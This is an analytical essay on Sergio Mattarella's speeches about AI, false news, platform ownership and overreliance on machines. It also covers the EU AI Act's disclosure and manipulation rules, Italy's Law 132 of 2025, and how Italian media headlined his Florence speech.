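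The vaccination example shows that false beliefs can do damage, but not how much of the decline comes from reading falsehoods online, since people also skip vaccines out of neglect or an older distrust of doctors. All of these examples could also happen without AI. Even if AI makes falsehoods easier to produce, more people won't necessarily believe them.

### A few owners

In Bari, Mattarella had asked what happens if AI stays in the hands of a few global players with enormous resources, who in practice escape all regulation. In his 2025 Ventaglio speech, he explained how such control might affect the news. He said digital platforms are environments that shape how people deal with each other, not simple containers. In his account, algorithms and an unscrupulous use of AI organise web content so that users end up in "obligatory channels", and a hidden mediator whose features and aims nobody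 knows stands between the reader and the news.

He returned to the subject of media ownership in 2026, in a letter for the thirtieth anniversary of Il Foglio, first published on 30 January 1996 (L'Unione Sarda, *Thirty years with Il Foglio*, 2026). According to Blitz Quotidiano, which quotes the letter at length, he listed concentrated ownership of the new media, the development of AI and the spread of fake news as challenges for liberal democracies. He saw a particularly high risk that uniform global communication, directed by interests, would replace pluralism. He told Il Foglio, an opinion paper, that newspapers matter because they act as a counter-power and stimulate critical thinking.

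In his speech to the ambassadors, Mattarella used a stronger phrase, translated into English as "obscure centres of power", for entities that escape the laws of states and have a great capacity to influence citizens. The Italian text from the Quirinale has "opachi", which is closer to "opaque". If he meant the big technology companies, "opaque" makes more sense, because they are well known but few outsiders can see how their systems choose what to show. He did not name them, and in that speech he mentioned AI only in connection with weapons.

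An owner can mislead people without publishing anything false. A feed that showed a voter only true reports of one party's scandals would give her a badly distorted picture, and fact-checking wouldn't fix it because every report would be accurate.

Mattarella describes the threat in two nearly opposite ways, though. He warned the students about closed circuits of thought, in which algorithms use people's data to keep each group away from contrary views, while in his letter to Il Foglio he warned of communication that is the same everywhere. In the first case citizens no longer share the same facts, and in the second they all hear the same thing. The two warnings are compatible only if the uniformity lies in who owns the system and what interests it serves, while the content varies from user to user. He has not said so, and the remedies would differ, since closed circuits call for more common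 ground and uniform communication calls for more variety.

### Letting a machine do the thinking

At the 2025 Ventaglio, Mattarella called AI a fascinating tool with immensely positive uses in health. He said that it can serve good or bad ends, like every scientific advance, but that the responsibility is greater because for the first time it touches the intellectual sphere. That isn't literally true, since calculators and search engines had already taken over some mental work, but unlike a calculator, AI can write an essay on whether to change the constitution or recommend which side to take.

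At a school in Naples that September, Mattarella (2025) warned in *Intervento del Presidente della Repubblica Sergio Mattarella alla cerimonia di inaugurazione* that the temptation to let AI do one's homework leads to cultural poverty and puts each student's intelligence to sleep. He said a tool can gain power over the person using it. He wanted students to think critically enough to choose for themselves and to feel that they are not copies of other people.

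He had given the secondary-school students another reason for caution. People tend to think that machines are neutral and that everything depends on the user. He said this is true of a moped, which you can ride once you have studied the highway code and got your licence. With computers, the result also depends on how somebody built the machine's way of reasoning, so a person needs to know something about that even to ask it good questions. He also told them about the poet Giacomo Leopardi, who in 1824, aged 26, imagined an academy holding a competition to build machines such as a perfect friend. Mattarella read the satire as a warning against conformism and dehumanisation.

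Mattarella expressed the same fear about politics when he accepted an honorary degree in Florence on 10 March 2026. In *Intervento del Presidente della Repubblica Sergio Mattarella alla cerimonia di conferimento* (Mattarella, 2026), he quoted the scholar Silvano Tosi's preface to a 1957 translation of *Democracy in America*. Tosi thought Tocqueville's most disturbing prophecy was of a despotism that looks philanthropic, acts as the individual's guardian and tends to perpetuate "the childhood of man". Mattarella asked his audience not to let such a regression happen.

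Mattarella was talking there about political tyranny. He had mentioned AI earlier in the speech, as something that is changing work and many other parts of life, but he did not connect the two. It is still natural to compare the passage with his remarks in Naples. People stop doing things for themselves because Tocqueville's guardian is kind. An AI system that gave honest and accurate advice on every vote could have the same effect, so better technology would not remove this worry.

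However, nobody judges public affairs entirely alone. Mattarella wants citizens to rely on journalists, whom he described to the students as "certifiers of truth". Relying on AI is worse only if it leaves people with less judging to do. Someone who reads two newspapers that disagree still has to make up her mind, unlike someone who accepts a single answer. But people can also ask an AI for the best case against their own view, which few newspapers would write for them. In Naples, Mattarella allowed for this kind of use, calling AI a precious opportunity provided that people challenge it and measure its output against their own intelligence. He offered no evidence on how many students do that.

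### What he wants done

In Florence, Mattarella repeated that it would be a mistake to fear or refuse AI tools that already support collective well-being and could do much more. He had also told the students that life is far more exciting now than when he was their age, and that AI would be valuable in every field.

He does want rules. He told the students that they should guarantee complete freedom to inform, which he called the oxygen of democratic life, and protect citizens from deliberately fabricated news, obscure sources and misuse of their personal data. These aims can conflict, because a rule strong enough to remove fabricated news gives somebody the power to decide what is fabricated. Mattarella also told the students that there is no Ministry of Truth.

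He can hold all of these views if the rules deal mainly with conduct. A law can make a publisher disclose that a machine wrote an article, or stop a company from using stolen data to target voters, without officials ruling on whether the article is true. But such rules don't cover many falsehoods, including lies written without AI by someone who seems honest. To counter those, he relies on journalists and on the critical spirit he wants schools to teach. He said that knowledge that protects people from "manipulative traps" is what separates a citizen from a mere user.

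Critical thinking is a good defence against a dubious story, but it works less well against a feed that leaves things out, because readers can't examine what they never see. Teaching it in schools also takes years to affect the electorate, since a fifteen-year-old who learns to check sources this year won't vote for another three years, and most voters left school long ago.

Mattarella looks to Europe to deal with the companies. In Bari he mentioned the EU's declaration on digital rights as a first answer, and asked whether anyone could rely on the good intentions of platform owners. In Florence he said it would be wise to recognise that the EU's AI rules are among the most advanced in the world, able to steer development and, if necessary, limit uses that conflict with fundamental rights. He has also urged Europe to build its own AI. In his end-of-year speech of 19 December 2025, published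 in English by the Quirinale (2025), he said that EU countries together have the resources for a transparent and secure model that respects rights.

Mattarella's newest proposal in Florence was to restrain an "increasingly exasperated" competition between a few players, with outcomes that science cannot at present predict. His reason was that developing models through machine learning could lead to a loss of control over the technology, a risk that the big companies sometimes acknowledge themselves. In September he had already called for restoring public authority over private technology giants, according to il Giornale's *Il monito di Mattarella sull'AI* (2026).

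He did not explain who would slow AI development, or how. Slowing it would also do little about false news, because people can already produce false articles in any quantity with existing models. A European AI might reduce dependence on a few foreign owners, but it would add a competitor to the race that he wants to slow. He may think a developer under European rules would behave better, but that is a different argument from the one for slowing down.

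### What the law requires of AI-made news

The EU AI Act comes quite close to his idea of regulating conduct. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required organisations and professionals to disclose when AI generated the text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to if a human has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. An edited newspaper can therefore print AI-written articles without a label, but a website that posts news clones with no editor must label them.

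The rule depends on editorial responsibility, not on whether the text is true, so a website may publish a falsehood if it is labelled or a person wrote it. The rule is also hard to enforce against operators of anonymous websites. The Act requires even a newspaper with an editor to disclose deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video.

Article 5 of the Act applies more directly to manipulation. It bans AI systems that use deceptive or subliminal techniques to distort people's behaviour, if they impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Lawyers could dispute whether a changed opinion on taxes, for example, counts as significant harm.

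Italy added its own rules in Law 132 of 2025. Under Article 4, the use of AI in news must not damage the freedom and pluralism of the media, or the objectivity, completeness, impartiality and fairness of information. This is very close to what Mattarella has been asking for, but it is a principle with no specific penalty. The law contains no general duty to label AI-written news, so labelling is left to the European rule.

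The criminal provisions are more definite. Anyone who harms a person by spreading, without their consent, AI-falsified images, video or voices of them that are likely to deceive faces one to five years in prison. This offence doesn't cover written articles. Italian law already punished anyone who uses deception to stop people exercising a political right or to make them exercise it against their will. Law 132 raises the penalty to between two and six years when the deception uses AI. A prosecutor would still have to connect the deception to what particular voters did, which is difficult when a false story has reached a million people.

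Mattarella promulgated Law 132 on 23 September 2025, the day after his speech in Naples. This was a constitutional duty, so it doesn't show whether he approves of the law. He had told the students that he had signed laws he thought were wrong, because parliament had passed them, and that people who treat his signature as agreement are mistaken.

### Can manipulation steer people's choices?

Mattarella gave no evidence in Florence for his claim that manipulation can steer opinions and choices. He did say that commercial steering is a familiar part of daily life. It presumably works some of the time, since advertisers pay for it. But that doesn't show that the same methods can change votes, because many voters have held their political views for years, while someone choosing between two brands of coffee has little at stake.

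A false story can also spread widely without changing anyone's choices if the people who believe it already disliked the politician it attacks. To test his claim, researchers would have to compare the choices of people who saw false stories online with those of people with similar views who did not.

Mattarella's claim in Florence was about manipulated information and false news on the web, so measuring how well chatbots persuade people would not settle whether he is right. A chatbot can answer a user's objections and hold their attention for a whole conversation, while a false article has to be noticed among many others, and its effect may depend on which friend shared it or how often it reappears. A chatbot can also persuade people using only true statements, and openly changing someone's mind with honest arguments is ordinary democratic debate. Persuasive chatbots are more relevant to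 his worry that people will hand their thinking to a machine.

### How the press reported Florence

After the AI passage, Mattarella spent much of the speech on regional autonomy, the health service and EU recovery money. The headlines on AI differed in emphasis. TG Toscana's *Mattarella a Firenze per il Festival delle Regioni* (2026) led with the need for regulation. RaiNews's headline, as copied by the aggregator Zazoom in *Mattarella a Firenze* (2026), led with his praise for the EU's rules. Luna's *Mattarella, l'allarme sulle fake news* (2026) put the steering of people's choices first and regulation second, and correctly attributed the steering to the web.

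The news agency Italpress split the passage into two stories. Italpress' *Mattarella "Le fake news manipolano già oggi l'informazione"* (2026) came first, and Italpress' *IA, Mattarella "Frenare competizione esasperata tra pochi soggetti"* (2026), on slowing the race between a few companies, followed about forty minutes later. Neither headline mentioned that Mattarella thinks it would be a mistake to reject AI, so a reader who saw only the headlines could easily have taken him for an opponent of the technology. He also didn't name a party or a bill, so politicians could applaud the speech without committing themselves to anything.

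The first Italpress headline has the words "fake news already manipulates information today" in quotation marks, but they do not appear in the published text. Mattarella said that manipulated information, partly through false news, can condition public opinion. The headline describes the effect of false news on information, whereas he was worried about its effect on citizens. Zazoom's *Mattarella e il monito sull'AI* (2026) uses nearly the same words, apparently taken from the Rome pages of Corriere della Sera. Mattarella may have departed from his text, or one newsroom may have copied the phrase from another without checking it against the speech.
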